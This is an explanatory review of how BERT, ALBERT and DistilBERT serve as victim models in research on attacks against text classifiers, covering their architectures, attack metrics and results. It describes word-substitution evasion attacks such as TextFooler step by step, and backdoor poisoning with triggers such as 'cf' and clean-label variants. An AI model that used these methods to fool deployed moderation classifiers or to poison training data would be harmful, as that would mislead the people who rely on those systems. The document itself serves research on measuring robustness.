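# BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT as Targets in Research on Attacks Against Text Classifiers

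## The three models and how attacks on them are measured

BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT are closely related language models from 2018 and 2019. Each converts text into numbers that a small added component can use to predict a label, such as positive or negative for a film review, offensive or inoffensive for a post, or sport or business for a news story. Researchers have since used them as targets when studying attacks on text classifiers. Some reword an input until the classifier mislabels it, and others tamper with the training data. The trained model that an attacker tries to fool is called the *victim model*.

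ALBERT and DistilBERT are smaller versions of BERT, reduced in quite different ways. The three models are therefore an obvious choice for testing whether a smaller model is easier to fool. The answer depends on what was reduced and on what the percentages in attack papers measure.

### From encoder to classifier

All three models are transformer encoders, which are neural networks that take in a whole text at once. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a self-attention step mixes information from all the other tokens, to the left and right, into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. By the last layer, the vector for "bank" in "river bank" differs from the one in "bank loan", although both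 started from the same entry in the lookup table.

The network learns general patterns of language in pretraining, which needs no human labels. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained the model on 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the token positions at random and trained the model to predict the original token at each. They replaced the token with a mask symbol at 80% of those positions and with a random token at 10%, and left it unchanged at the remaining 10%. This mix was meant to keep the model from depending on the mask symbol, which never appears in later use. They also trained the model to predict whether one passage followed another in the source.

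Fine-tuning turns the encoder into a classifier. Every input begins with a special classification token, and the final vector of that token, $C$, represents the whole text. The researcher adds a single matrix $W$ with one row per label and computes $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^T)$, which gives a probability for each label. With two labels and vectors 768 numbers long, $W$ has 1,536 numbers. All other weights come from pretraining, and training on labelled examples then adjusts them together with $W$. Devlin and colleagues report that replicating any result in their paper takes at most an hour on one of Google's TPU chips, or a few hours on a graphics card. Each task gets its own fine-tuned copy, so a figure for "BERT under attack" describes one copy trained on one dataset.

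### Where the parameters are

BERT-base, the version that most of this literature means by "BERT", has 12 layers, a width of 768, an inner width of 3,072 in the feed-forward step, and about 110 million parameters in total. In each layer, the attention step has four 768 × 768 matrices, with about 2.4 million parameters, and the feed-forward step has two 768 × 3,072 matrices, with about 4.7 million. That makes about 7.1 million parameters per layer and 85.1 million across all twelve. The word embedding table has one row of 768 numbers per vocabulary entry, and the released lowercase version has 30,522 entries, which adds 23.4 million. Position vectors and a small final layer called the pooler add about another million.

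DistilBERT keeps BERT's width and vocabulary but has half the layers. Sanh, Debut and colleagues at Hugging Face, who introduced the model in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019), also removed the pooler and the vectors that mark which of two passages a token belongs to. The six layers have 42.5 million parameters and the embeddings still have 23.4 million, for a total of about 66 million. Halving the layers removes only 40% of the parameters because the embedding table stays the same size.

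ALBERT goes much further down by another route. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, made two changes to BERT's design:

- They factorised the embeddings. Each vocabulary entry gets a vector of only 128 numbers, and one shared matrix of 128 × 768 stretches it to full width. The table shrinks from 30,000 × 768 to 30,000 × 128, or 3.8 million parameters, and the stretching matrix costs a further 0.1 million.
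- They gave all twelve layers the same weights. ALBERT-base has a single layer's worth of parameters, 7.1 million, and runs the text through it twelve times.

ALBERT has fewer parameters than BERT mainly because its layers share weights. In the ALBERT paper's comparison, smaller embeddings alone reduced a model from 108 million parameters to 89 million, and adding weight sharing across layers reduced it to 12 million.

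| | BERT-base | ALBERT-base | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer passes per text | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Distinct sets of layer weights | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Parameters in layers | 85.1M | 7.1M | 42.5M |
| Parameters in word embeddings | 23.4M | 3.8M | 23.4M |
| Everything else | 1.0M | 0.8M | 0.4M |
| Total | about 110M | about 11.7M | about 66M |

Published parameter counts differ by a million or so because researchers round differently and include different parameters. In *KALLIMA*, a paper on backdoor attacks, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022) list 110 million parameters for the version of BERT they attacked, 11 million for ALBERT and 67 million for DistilBERT.

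A model's parameter count measures how much it has to store and is a poor guide to how much it has to compute. ALBERT-base passes every token through twelve layers of 7.1 million parameters each, as BERT-base does, but its twelve layers share the same parameters. Lan and colleagues measured training speed relative to a larger BERT and found a speed-up of 5.6 for ALBERT-base and 4.7 for BERT-base, so ALBERT-base trained only 1.2 times as fast with about a tenth of the parameters. DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT-base, so it computes less. Sanh and colleagues ran both models on one processor, one input at a time, and DistilBERT took 410 seconds to complete a test that took BERT-base 668.

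The name ALBERT also covers larger models, up to an "xxlarge" version with a width of 4,096 and 235 million parameters, which trains about three times more slowly than BERT-large. The record benchmark scores in the ALBERT paper come from that version and are weak evidence of how well the 12-million-parameter model performs.

### How DistilBERT learned from BERT

Knowledge distillation trains a small student model to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer. A teacher's output contains more information because it also ranks the wrong answers. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of an image classifier that rarely mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but makes that mistake many times more often than it mistakes a BMW for a carrot.

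For DistilBERT the "answers" are vocabulary entries at a masked position. After the words "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", BERT-base gives high probability to "day" and "life", and then comes a long tail with "future", "story" and "world" in it. The student learns to match the whole distribution. With $t_i$ for the teacher's probability of entry $i$ and $s_i$ for the student's, the distillation loss is

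$$L_{ce} = -\sum_i t_i \log s_i$$

and it is smallest when the two distributions agree. (Sanh and colleagues print it without the minus sign, which a quantity to be minimised needs.)

The difficulty is that a confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer, and the informative tail then barely affects the loss. Temperature deals with this. A model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

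$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A higher $T$ shrinks the gaps between scores and flattens the distribution. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives a three-class example in which a temperature of 3 turns probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 into 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. Dividing the scores by 3 is equivalent to taking the cube root of each probability and rescaling the results to sum to one. The classes stay in the same order, but the two unlikely ones now have probabilities large enough for the student to learn from. Teacher and student use the same temperature during training, and afterwards the student returns to $T = 1$.

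Raising $T$ shrinks the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each parameter, in proportion to $1/T^2$. Hinton and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying the distillation loss by $T^2$ when combining it with an ordinary loss on the correct answers. They also show that at very high temperatures, distillation amounts to matching the teacher's raw scores directly.

DistilBERT's full objective adds two terms to the distillation loss: BERT's own masked-word loss, and a cosine loss that aligns DistilBERT's internal vectors with BERT's. Sanh and colleagues initialised DistilBERT's six layers by copying every other layer of BERT. When they started from random weights instead, the average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, fell by 3.7 points. Removing the distillation loss lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing the masked-word loss lowered it by only 0.3.

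DistilBERT is distilled from BERT during pretraining. Researchers who want a DistilBERT sentiment classifier usually fine-tune the pretrained model on labelled reviews, without using a BERT sentiment classifier. Other compression methods distil from a BERT already fine-tuned for the task, and the resulting student models may well behave differently under attack.

The tokenizers matter too, because word-level attacks change the words that the tokenizer splits. BERT uses WordPiece. DistilBERT's teacher was the lowercase BERT-base, according to *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023), and the two models have to share a vocabulary because the loss compares their probabilities entry by entry. ALBERT's vocabulary is about the same size but is built with SentencePiece. An unusual synonym inserted by an attacker will therefore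 reach BERT and DistilBERT as the same sequence of fragments, but may reach ALBERT as a different one. A difference in robustness between ALBERT and BERT could thus come from the shared weights, the narrow embeddings, the tokenizer or the pretraining, and comparing the two models alone does not isolate the cause.

### What the attacker can touch

Attacks on classifiers fall into two families, evasion and poisoning, according to when the attacker acts. These terms come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of the field by NIST, the US standards institute. In an evasion attack, also called a test-time attack, the model is already trained and the attacker changes only the input. The altered input is an *adversarial example* if it makes the model err without changing the correct label. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data, and the damage appears later.

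Test-time attacks differ in how much the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the prediction would respond to a small change in each token's vector. An attacker with black-box access can only submit texts (each submission is a *query*) and see the output. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box access into two kinds. With soft-label access, the model returns a probability for each label. With hard-label access, it returns only the predicted label, so the attacker cannot tell a change that nearly worked from one that did nothing.

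Soft-label access makes a simple search possible. Chen and colleagues give the example of a news item that begins "researchers have identified more genetic mutations" and ends with "cot death". The classifier assigns it to world news with probability 0.9946. Their program masks each word in turn and records how far the probability drops. It ranks "cot" as the most important word and "mutations" second, then tries replacements in that order. Changing "cot" to "sleep" lowers the probability to 0.9117, and also changing "mutations" to "mutants" lowers it to 0.6966. The program stops there because Chen and colleagues want a weakened example to use as poison. A test-time attack would continue until the label changed. TextFooler, a word-substitution attack, ranks words by importance in much the same way. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) tested it on BERT and two older kinds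 of classifier.

Ranking the words takes one query per word, and each replacement tried takes another. Liang and colleagues allow 100 queries per text in their main experiments, while the Yelp reviews in their test average 133 words. An attack that masked every word of an average review once would reach that limit before trying any synonyms. Success rates measured under different query limits are therefore not comparable, even for the same victim model and dataset.

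An attacker who cannot query the victim model can use a *transfer attack*, in which they build the altered texts against a surrogate model they control and then submit them to the real target. *VertAttack* (Rusert, 2024) treats this as the realistic case for content moderation, since websites rarely share the classifier they use.

In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker instead adds a small number of altered examples to the training data, all containing a *trigger*. The trigger can be a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence such as "I watch this movie", or a style, such as the slightly formal English produced by translating a sentence into Chinese and back. A model trained on this data behaves normally unless the input contains the trigger, in which case it outputs the label the attacker chose. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to part of the training data but knows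 nothing about the victim model's architecture or training procedure. This is plausible for anyone who trains on text from third parties.

In the cruder version, the attacker adds the trigger to negative reviews and labels them positive. A person who checks the data may notice the wrong labels. A *clean-label* attack adds the trigger only to reviews that really are positive, so nothing looks wrong. But the model can classify those reviews correctly from their content, so it is less likely to learn the trigger. Weakening the examples first, as with the "cot death" item, is meant to make the content less useful and the trigger more useful.

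### What the percentages count

Three measures describe most test-time attacks. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model labels correctly. *Attack success rate* is the share of those initially correct predictions that the attack turns wrong. *After-attack accuracy* is the share of all tested inputs that the model still labels correctly once each has been attacked. Suppose a test has $N$ inputs, the model gets $C$ of them right, and the attack flips $F$ of those. Then

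$$\text{after-attack accuracy} = \frac{C - F}{N} = \frac{C}{N}\left(1 - \frac{F}{C}\right)$$

which is clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Suppose a model classifies 920 of 1,000 sentences correctly and an attack flips 805 of those 920. Clean accuracy is 92%, the attack success rate is 805/920, or 87.5%, and after-attack accuracy is 115/1,000, or 11.5%. Multiplying clean accuracy by the attack's failure rate gives the same after-attack accuracy, 0.92 × 0.125 = 0.115.

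The formula also gives the success rate when a paper omits it. In *RoSearch*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2021) ran TextFooler against BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. They report that accuracy fell from 92.3% to 12.4%, with an average of 169 queries. If both percentages refer to the same sentences, the success rate was 1 − 12.4/92.3, or about 87%.

That condition often fails because attacks are slow, so researchers commonly run them on a sample. Liang and colleagues drew 1,000 texts per dataset, and for SST-2 they kept only sentences of more than ten tokens. Combining a success rate from such a sample with a clean accuracy from the full test set gives a number that applies to neither the sample nor the full set.

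Differences in the denominator cause more trouble than differences in the sample. In the example above, the definition used here gives an attack success rate of 87.5%. Dividing the 805 flips by all 1,000 sentences gives 80.5%, and adding the 80 sentences that the model had wrong from the start to those flips gives 88.5%. Either figure could also be called the "attack success rate". Liang and colleagues define theirs as the proportion of successfully misclassified examples, which leaves the denominator unclear. For transfer attacks, researchers must also choose which altered texts to count. Guo and colleagues count only those that had already fooled the surrogate, whereas Rusert computes accuracy over all the texts, including those on which the attack had failed.

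A success rate also means little without a measure of how much the attacker changed the text. The usual measure is the perturbation rate, the fraction of words replaced, so replacing two words in a 20-word sentence gives a rate of 10%. Many papers add a similarity score, computed by a separate model that turns the original and altered sentences into vectors and compares them. Both measures are automatic substitutes for checking the actual requirement, that a human reader would still give the altered text its original label.

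The *backdoor success rate* is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that receive the attacker's chosen label. Including inputs that already belong to the chosen class would inflate the rate. For example, if a clean two-class model is 92% accurate on each class and the trigger has no effect, the model still labels 8% of triggered negative reviews "positive" through ordinary error. If the test also includes an equal number of triggered positive reviews, the rate rises to 50%. Researchers also report clean accuracy and compare it with that of a model trained on unpoisoned data, because a noticeable drop would reveal the backdoor.

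The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples that the attacker altered, and papers again divide by different totals. Chen and colleagues divide by the size of the target class. Their 10% on SST-2, which has two classes, is 5% of the whole training set, or 346 of 6,920 sentences. On AG's News, which has four classes, 10% is 2.5% of the whole training set, or 3,000 articles.

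## Why attack papers test on these models

When Jin and colleagues published TextFooler in 2019, BERT was less than a year old and almost nobody had attacked it as a text classifier. Earlier attacks had mostly targeted convolutional and recurrent networks, which were less accurate than BERT. Many later researchers used TextFooler as a baseline and tested their own attacks on the same datasets and victim model.

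### TextFooler on a five-word sentence

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example of TextFooler. A BERT sentiment classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% probability. TextFooler replaces "Perfect" with "Spotless", and the classifier rates the new sentence as negative with 100% probability. The attacker sees only the label and the probabilities. The intermediate numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

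TextFooler begins by ranking the words. It deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier with the remaining four. If $F_Y(X)$ is the probability that the classifier gives the original label $Y$ on text $X$, the importance of word $w$ is

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

where $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without $w$. Suppose "performance by the actor" is still positive, but with a probability of 0.70. Then "perfect" scores 0.99 − 0.70 = 0.29. If a deletion changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability. Had the positive probability dropped to 0.40, "perfect" would have scored (0.99 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.01) = 1.18. Words whose removal flips the label therefore tend to go to the top of the list. TextFooler then drops stop words, here "by" and "the", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

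TextFooler then searches for synonyms of the top word, "perfect". It looks up the 50 nearest words in a table of word vectors built for finding synonyms and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech, such as "perfectly". It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a model called the Universal Sentence Encoder to score how similar the new sentence is to the old one. It discards candidates that score below a preset threshold.

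TextFooler queries the model once for each remaining candidate. If any candidates change the label, TextFooler picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. This is how the attack could succeed with "spotless" as the only replacement. If none changes the label, TextFooler keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the original label and moves on to "performance" or "actor", whichever ranks higher. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without changing the label.

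Much of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words to choose which ones to change. Jin and colleagues also ran a version that changed the same share of words but picked them at random. On MR, a set of film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% under the random version and 11.5% under the full attack.

### What happened to BERT and the older networks

Jin and colleagues attacked three classifiers, WordCNN, WordLSTM and BERT, on 1,000 test texts per dataset. WordCNN is a convolutional network that processes windows of three to five words, and WordLSTM is a recurrent network that processes the text in sequence. Both start from pretrained word vectors, but only BERT starts from a whole pretrained network. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the attack.

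| Dataset | Average words | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT | Words changed, BERT | Queries per text, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film-review sentences) | 20 | 78.0 → 2.8 | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG's News (topics) | 43 | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 152 | 93.8 → 1.1 | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 | 6.1% | 1,134 |
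| Fake News (real or fake) | 885 | 96.7 → 15.9 | 94.0 → 16.4 | 97.8 → 19.3 | 11.7% | 4,403 |

BERT's results convert to attack success rates ranging from 80% on Fake News to 93% on Yelp. Although BERT lost most of its accuracy, it was the most robust of the three classifiers. It had the highest accuracy after the attack in every row, and TextFooler had to change more words and make more queries to fool it.

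Jin and colleagues concluded that more accurate models are generally harder to attack. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because most of it comes from one model. The pattern fails for the two older networks on AG's News and Fake News, where WordLSTM was slightly less accurate than WordCNN before the attack and slightly more accurate after it. It also fails on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.4% to 4.0%, while the accuracy of an older model, ESIM, fell from 86.5% to 5.1%.

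The Fake News row has a different explanation. TextFooler could easily make the classifier call a real article fake, but the reverse was much harder, and an average over both classes hides that difference.

### Using BERT to attack BERT

TextFooler's synonym table lists the same synonyms for a word in every context, so it sometimes gives a synonym for the wrong sense. In one failed example, "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money". BERT can be used to avoid this problem because it was pretrained to predict which words fit a given position.

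*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT's word predictions as the source of replacements. It leaves the chosen word visible and takes BERT's other predictions for that position, which tend to stay closer to the original than predictions for a masked word. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", for example, "dog" fits equally well but changes the meaning. Leaving the word visible also takes less computation, since a single pass through BERT gives candidates for every position in the text, whereas masking needs a new pass for each word.

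When an attack uses BERT to suggest replacement words, rarer words need extra steps because BERT splits them into fragments. *Semantic Stealth* (2024) describes finding replacements for the fragments, trying combinations of them and joining the results into ordinary words. BERT also doesn't separate synonyms from antonyms, because words like "good" and "bad" appear in the same kinds of sentence. For sentiment tasks, Li and colleagues use a dictionary to filter out antonyms.

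The attacker's BERT is the original pretrained model, and the victim is a fine-tuned copy. *Breaking BERT* (2025), a paper on attacking a tweet classifier, says this method has higher success rates and changes fewer words than earlier attacks. But because the two models share a vocabulary and most of their training, the method could look stronger against BERT than it would against an unrelated model.

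### How a toolkit made the victims standard

By 2020 there were many attacks and no good way to rank them. Morris and colleagues complained that researchers often tested their attacks on different data samples and different victim models. Anyone who wanted a fair comparison had to reimplement the older attack from its published description, and such descriptions often leave out small details. The TextFooler paper, for example, describes comparing each altered sentence with the original, but its pseudocode compares it with the sentence as altered so far. The two versions can give different results after the first replacement.

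TextAttack is an open-source toolkit that builds every attack from four interchangeable components. The table shows these components for TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

| Component | What it settles | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal function | When the attack has succeeded | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Transformation | Which changes to try | Nearest words in the synonym table | Words that BERT predicts for the position |
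| Constraints | Which changes to allow | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Sentence similarity, a cap on words changed |
| Search method | Which word to change next | Most important first | Most important first |

The two attacks differ mainly in where the replacement words come from. With the toolkit, a researcher can swap that one component and keep the rest of the attack unchanged. The first release included ready-made versions of 16 published attacks.

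Morris and colleagues also distributed 82 trained models to attack, including convolutional and recurrent networks, BERT and other transformers. A single command loads one of these models and its test data and runs the attack. Their example commands load a BERT fine-tuned on MR, another fine-tuned on SST-2, and a DistilBERT fine-tuned to judge whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. None of the examples uses ALBERT.

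Morris and colleagues then repeated five published attacks on two kinds of victim model, a recurrent network and BERT-base. Their results often differed from the published ones, even though the attack, dataset and type of model were nominally the same. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on AG's News was 86.7% in the original paper and 79.5% in TextAttack. On IMDB it was 85.0% in the original and 100% in TextAttack, although the TextAttack figure comes from only 100 reviews. BAE, which takes its replacement words from BERT, differed by 13 points on MR (48.3% published, 61.5% in TextAttack). Differences in implementation, sampling and the particular trained copy of the model could each explain part of these gaps. They are a good reason to give all researchers the same copy of the victim model, and to avoid reading too much into a difference of a few points between papers.

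### Reasons on record and reasons inferred

Researchers seldom explain at length why they chose a victim, but some of their reasons are on record.

One reason researchers test on BERT is its standing as a classifier. It was the obvious choice in 2019, and some researchers still cite its performance. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) chose mostly Arabic and multilingual relatives of BERT, citing BERT's state-of-the-art results in text classification. That reason was sound when BERT was new, but by 2026 it mostly reflected the model's reputation.

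Another well-documented reason is comparability with earlier work. Jin and colleagues released their code, trained victim models and test texts so that others could benchmark against them. Mein, Hartman and Morris (2020), in *FireBERT*, downloaded those models and used them as the baseline for a defence. Liang and colleagues, who introduced PivotAttack in 2026, say they chose WordCNN, WordLSTM and BERT following a 2024 paper by Zhu and colleagues. They took their Yelp, Yahoo and MR test texts from the public release of a 2021 attack. Even the window sizes, number of filters, dropout rate and word vectors of their WordCNN are the same as in the one Jin and colleagues trained seven years earlier.

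Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) chose DistilBERT for *Evasion Attacks* because it keeps much of BERT's ability but is smaller and needs less computing power, which suited a small educational experiment.

Computing time is only an inferred reason for testing on BERT itself, but the query counts strongly support it. Adding up the last column of the results table and multiplying by 1,000 texts gives nearly 7 million queries for one attack on one type of victim, and some of the other attacks need more. In *TextAttack*, a companion paper on the toolkit's design, Morris, Yoo and Qi (2020) ran two attacks against BERT on SST-2 sentences. One averaged 1,029 queries per sentence and the other 3,745. Caching earlier results avoided most of those calls to the model, because both attacks often queried the same texts again. Even so, they found that running the models was the main bottleneck for many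 attacks.

A researcher with a local copy of BERT can run the millions of queries that a large comparison of attacks may need. PivotAttack's main comparison covers eight attacks, eight victims and five datasets of 1,000 texts, with up to 100 queries per text, for a total of as many as 32 million queries. Liang and colleagues ran all the paper's experiments on one consumer graphics card. Commercial services allow far fewer queries. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested sentiment classifiers from Alibaba and Google in *SEP-Attack*, query limits restricted them to 100 reviews and a shorter list of rival attacks.

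This research depends on public weights. Anyone can download BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, fine-tune them and attack the resulting classifiers without asking permission. This reason isn't given in these papers, perhaps because it seems too obvious to mention.

Liang and colleagues describe ALBERT and DistilBERT as efficient variants and include them to widen the range of victim models. None of their five research questions concerns model size. Readers can compare the results for the three models by size, but the study wasn't designed for that comparison.

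### The practice in 2026

Alajmi and colleagues list the models attacked in eleven black-box studies from 2018 to 2024, several of them on Arabic text. Neither of the two 2018 studies uses BERT. Eight of the nine later ones use BERT or AraBERT, an Arabic version, and the ninth uses RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but a different training recipe. DistilBERT appears in one study. The list is short and was chosen for relevance to Alajmi and colleagues' own work, so the proportions are only a rough guide, but the shift to BERT and its variants after 2018 is clear enough.

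Recent papers have added newer models without dropping the old ones. PivotAttack's victim models include BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT and two small generative models, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion. Liu and colleagues test their transfer attack, SEP-Attack, mainly on BERT, a recurrent network and a convolutional network, but also on Llama 3, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. They use ALBERT only as a surrogate.

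Hummel and colleagues ran real attacks on an image classifier, but they did not search for a successful attack on DistilBERT. They fine-tuned it to detect spam in text messages and tried only a few fixed changes, such as writing "cust0mer" for "customer", adding spaces and ending with a polite phrase. No spam message passed as legitimate. This result indicates very little about how well DistilBERT would resist an attacker, because TextFooler would have kept querying the classifier until it found a change that worked.

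### The case against the habit

Testing two attacks on the same victim model is the right way to decide which is better. But readers make a mistake when they treat the resulting numbers as facts about BERT, or about language models in general.

An attack's success can be partly specific to one trained copy of a model. Mein and colleagues used IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the BERT released by Jin and colleagues, which labelled only 0.2% of them correctly. They then fine-tuned a new BERT on unaltered reviews. Its accuracy on clean reviews was almost identical (90.5%, against 90.6%), but it labelled 82.7% of the altered reviews correctly. On altered examples from MultiNLI, a sentence-pair task, the new copy reached 50.1% accuracy and the released one 2.9%. Mein and colleagues concluded that TextFooler overfits to a specific tuned model.

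That conclusion applies to the altered texts, which TextFooler had fitted to one copy. It doesn't show that the fresh copy was robust, because a new attack aimed at that copy could find new weaknesses. Such an attack would likely work, since TextFooler succeeded at least 79% of the time against each BERT classifier in the TextAttack collection. BERT classifiers seem to be commonly vulnerable to this kind of search, though the words that fool them vary from copy to copy.

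Attack results vary even more between types of model. Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT and gave them to two older networks, WordCNN and WordLSTM, which still classified 84.1% and 85.1% of them correctly.

Adding ALBERT and DistilBERT to a study that already tests BERT gives limited additional evidence that an attack works on other kinds of models, because both use BERT's basic design and masked-word training. DistilBERT also started from BERT's weights. An attack that works on all three may be exploiting something they have in common but other models lack.

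The generative models in the 2026 papers are only a partial remedy. Some of them classify text quite differently from BERT. Gemma 3 received a written instruction and no training on the task, whereas every BERT victim was trained on thousands of labelled examples. PivotAttack fooled Gemma more often than BERT on all five datasets, but the two models also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. None of these papers tested a frontier model of 2026. They used the smallest or nearly smallest versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and Llama 3, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 were at least two years old when SEP-Attack appeared.

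## Clean accuracy in published benchmarks

BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT classify text about equally well when they are not under attack. The best like-for-like evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned all three for three epochs with the same optimiser and learning rate before inserting backdoors.

The three datasets are SST-2, OLID and AG's News. SST-2 contains positive and negative sentences from film reviews. *Ask Me Anything* (2022), a paper on prompting, includes the negative example "in terms of execution this movie is careless and unfocused". OLID contains Twitter messages that annotators marked as offensive or not. AG's News contains news items on four topics: world, sport, business, and science and technology. The columns for the three models show percentage accuracy on the test texts.

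| Dataset | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT | Test texts | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.04 | 92.20 | 89.90 | 1,821 | 6,920 |
| OLID | 84.87 | 83.47 | 85.80 | 859 | 11,916 |
| AG's News | 94.07 | 93.95 | 93.89 | 7,600 | 120,000 |

Each model has the highest clean accuracy on one of the three datasets. On SST-2, BERT labelled 1,676 sentences correctly, ALBERT 3 more and DistilBERT 39 fewer. On OLID, DistilBERT labelled 8 more messages correctly than BERT, and ALBERT 12 fewer. On AG's News, the best model labelled only 13 more of the 7,600 articles correctly than the worst.

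### Which gaps could be chance

A test set is a sample, and a different sample of film reviews would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures how much. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ texts, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of BERT's accuracy on SST-2 is $\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.08 / 1821}$, or about 0.64 percentage points. It is about 1.2 points on OLID, which has the smallest test set, and 0.3 points on AG's News. Researchers usually attribute differences within about two standard errors to chance. The gap between two models has a larger standard error because it combines the errors of both. For BERT and DistilBERT on SST-2, it is about 0.95 points, and their gap of 2.1 points is a little over twice that.

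This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples, but both models labelled the same sentences. A sarcastic review may fool both, and a plain one will fool neither. Such sentences cannot show which model is better, so a paired test ignores them and looks only at the sentences on which exactly one model was right. If BERT alone was right on $b$ sentences and DistilBERT alone on $c$, then McNemar's test, the usual paired test for this case, computes

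$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value above 1.96 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good.

Chen and colleagues give only total scores, so $b$ and $c$ are unknown, but the totals limit their possible values. On SST-2, BERT made 145 errors and DistilBERT 184, so $b - c$ is 39 and the models disagreed on at most 329 sentences. If they disagreed on all 329, meaning they had no errors in common, $z$ is 39/√329, or 2.15. If they disagreed on about 150, $z$ is 3.2. DistilBERT's deficit on SST-2 therefore passes the test whatever the overlap in errors, although one narrow pass would be modest evidence in a table with nine pairs of scores to compare.

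ALBERT classified three more sentences correctly than BERT, but this difference is not statistically significant, however much the two models' errors overlap. Even if the models disagreed on only those three sentences, two equally good models would produce a 3–0 split, in favor of either one, one time in four.

DistilBERT's lead over BERT on OLID would be statistically significant only if the two models disagreed on about a dozen messages or fewer, which is unlikely because each made more than 120 errors. The 13-article gap on AG's News would require a similarly unlikely degree of agreement. The 20-message gap between DistilBERT and ALBERT on OLID would be significant if they disagreed on fewer than about 90 messages. That is possible, but checking it would require the models' individual predictions.

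### Fine-tuning the same model twice

A paired test compares one trained copy of each model, so it does not show whether DistilBERT would score lower again if someone fine-tuned both models afresh. Fine-tuning randomly sets the starting values of the classification matrix, the order of the training texts, and which parts of the network dropout switches off at each step. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so the same recipe with a different seed gives a somewhat different classifier.

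Chen and colleagues mention no seeds or repeated runs in their training details, so each score may come from a single training run. Their twelve poisoned classifiers for SST-2 have clean accuracies from 91.16% to 92.09%, a range of 17 sentences, which gives a rough idea of how much scores can vary. The poison may explain part of that range, but it is much wider than ALBERT's lead of three sentences.

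The ALBERT paper contains a small discrepancy of the same kind. Lan and colleagues give ALBERT-base an accuracy of 81.6% on MNLI, a sentence-pair task, in some tables and 82.0% in others. They don't explain the difference, which could come from a second run or a copying error.

Scores vary between fine-tuning runs, so researchers usually fine-tune each model several times. Sanh and colleagues report the median of five runs for BERT and DistilBERT, and Lan and colleagues do the same for the GLUE tasks whose scores vary most. A median keeps one unusually good or failed run from deciding the comparison, but readers also need the spread of scores to know whether a gap between models is larger than the variation between runs.

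### The scores in the original papers

The DistilBERT and ALBERT papers both report accuracy on the 872-sentence development set of SST-2, one of the GLUE tasks. Sanh and colleagues report 92.7% for BERT-base and 91.3% for DistilBERT, a difference of about 12 sentences. Lan and colleagues report 92.8% for BERT-base and 90.3% for ALBERT-base, a difference of about 22 sentences.

The absolute scores are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues because "SST-2" refers to two training sets of different sizes. Chen and colleagues used 6,920 sentences, while the GLUE version has about 67,300 items, according to *Inside the Black Box* (2024). Most of the extra items are fragments of the same sentences. *Word Embeddings and Their Use In Sentence Classification Tasks* (2016) explains that the treebank behind SST-2 has labels for individual phrases, and that training on these makes the set about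 ten times larger.

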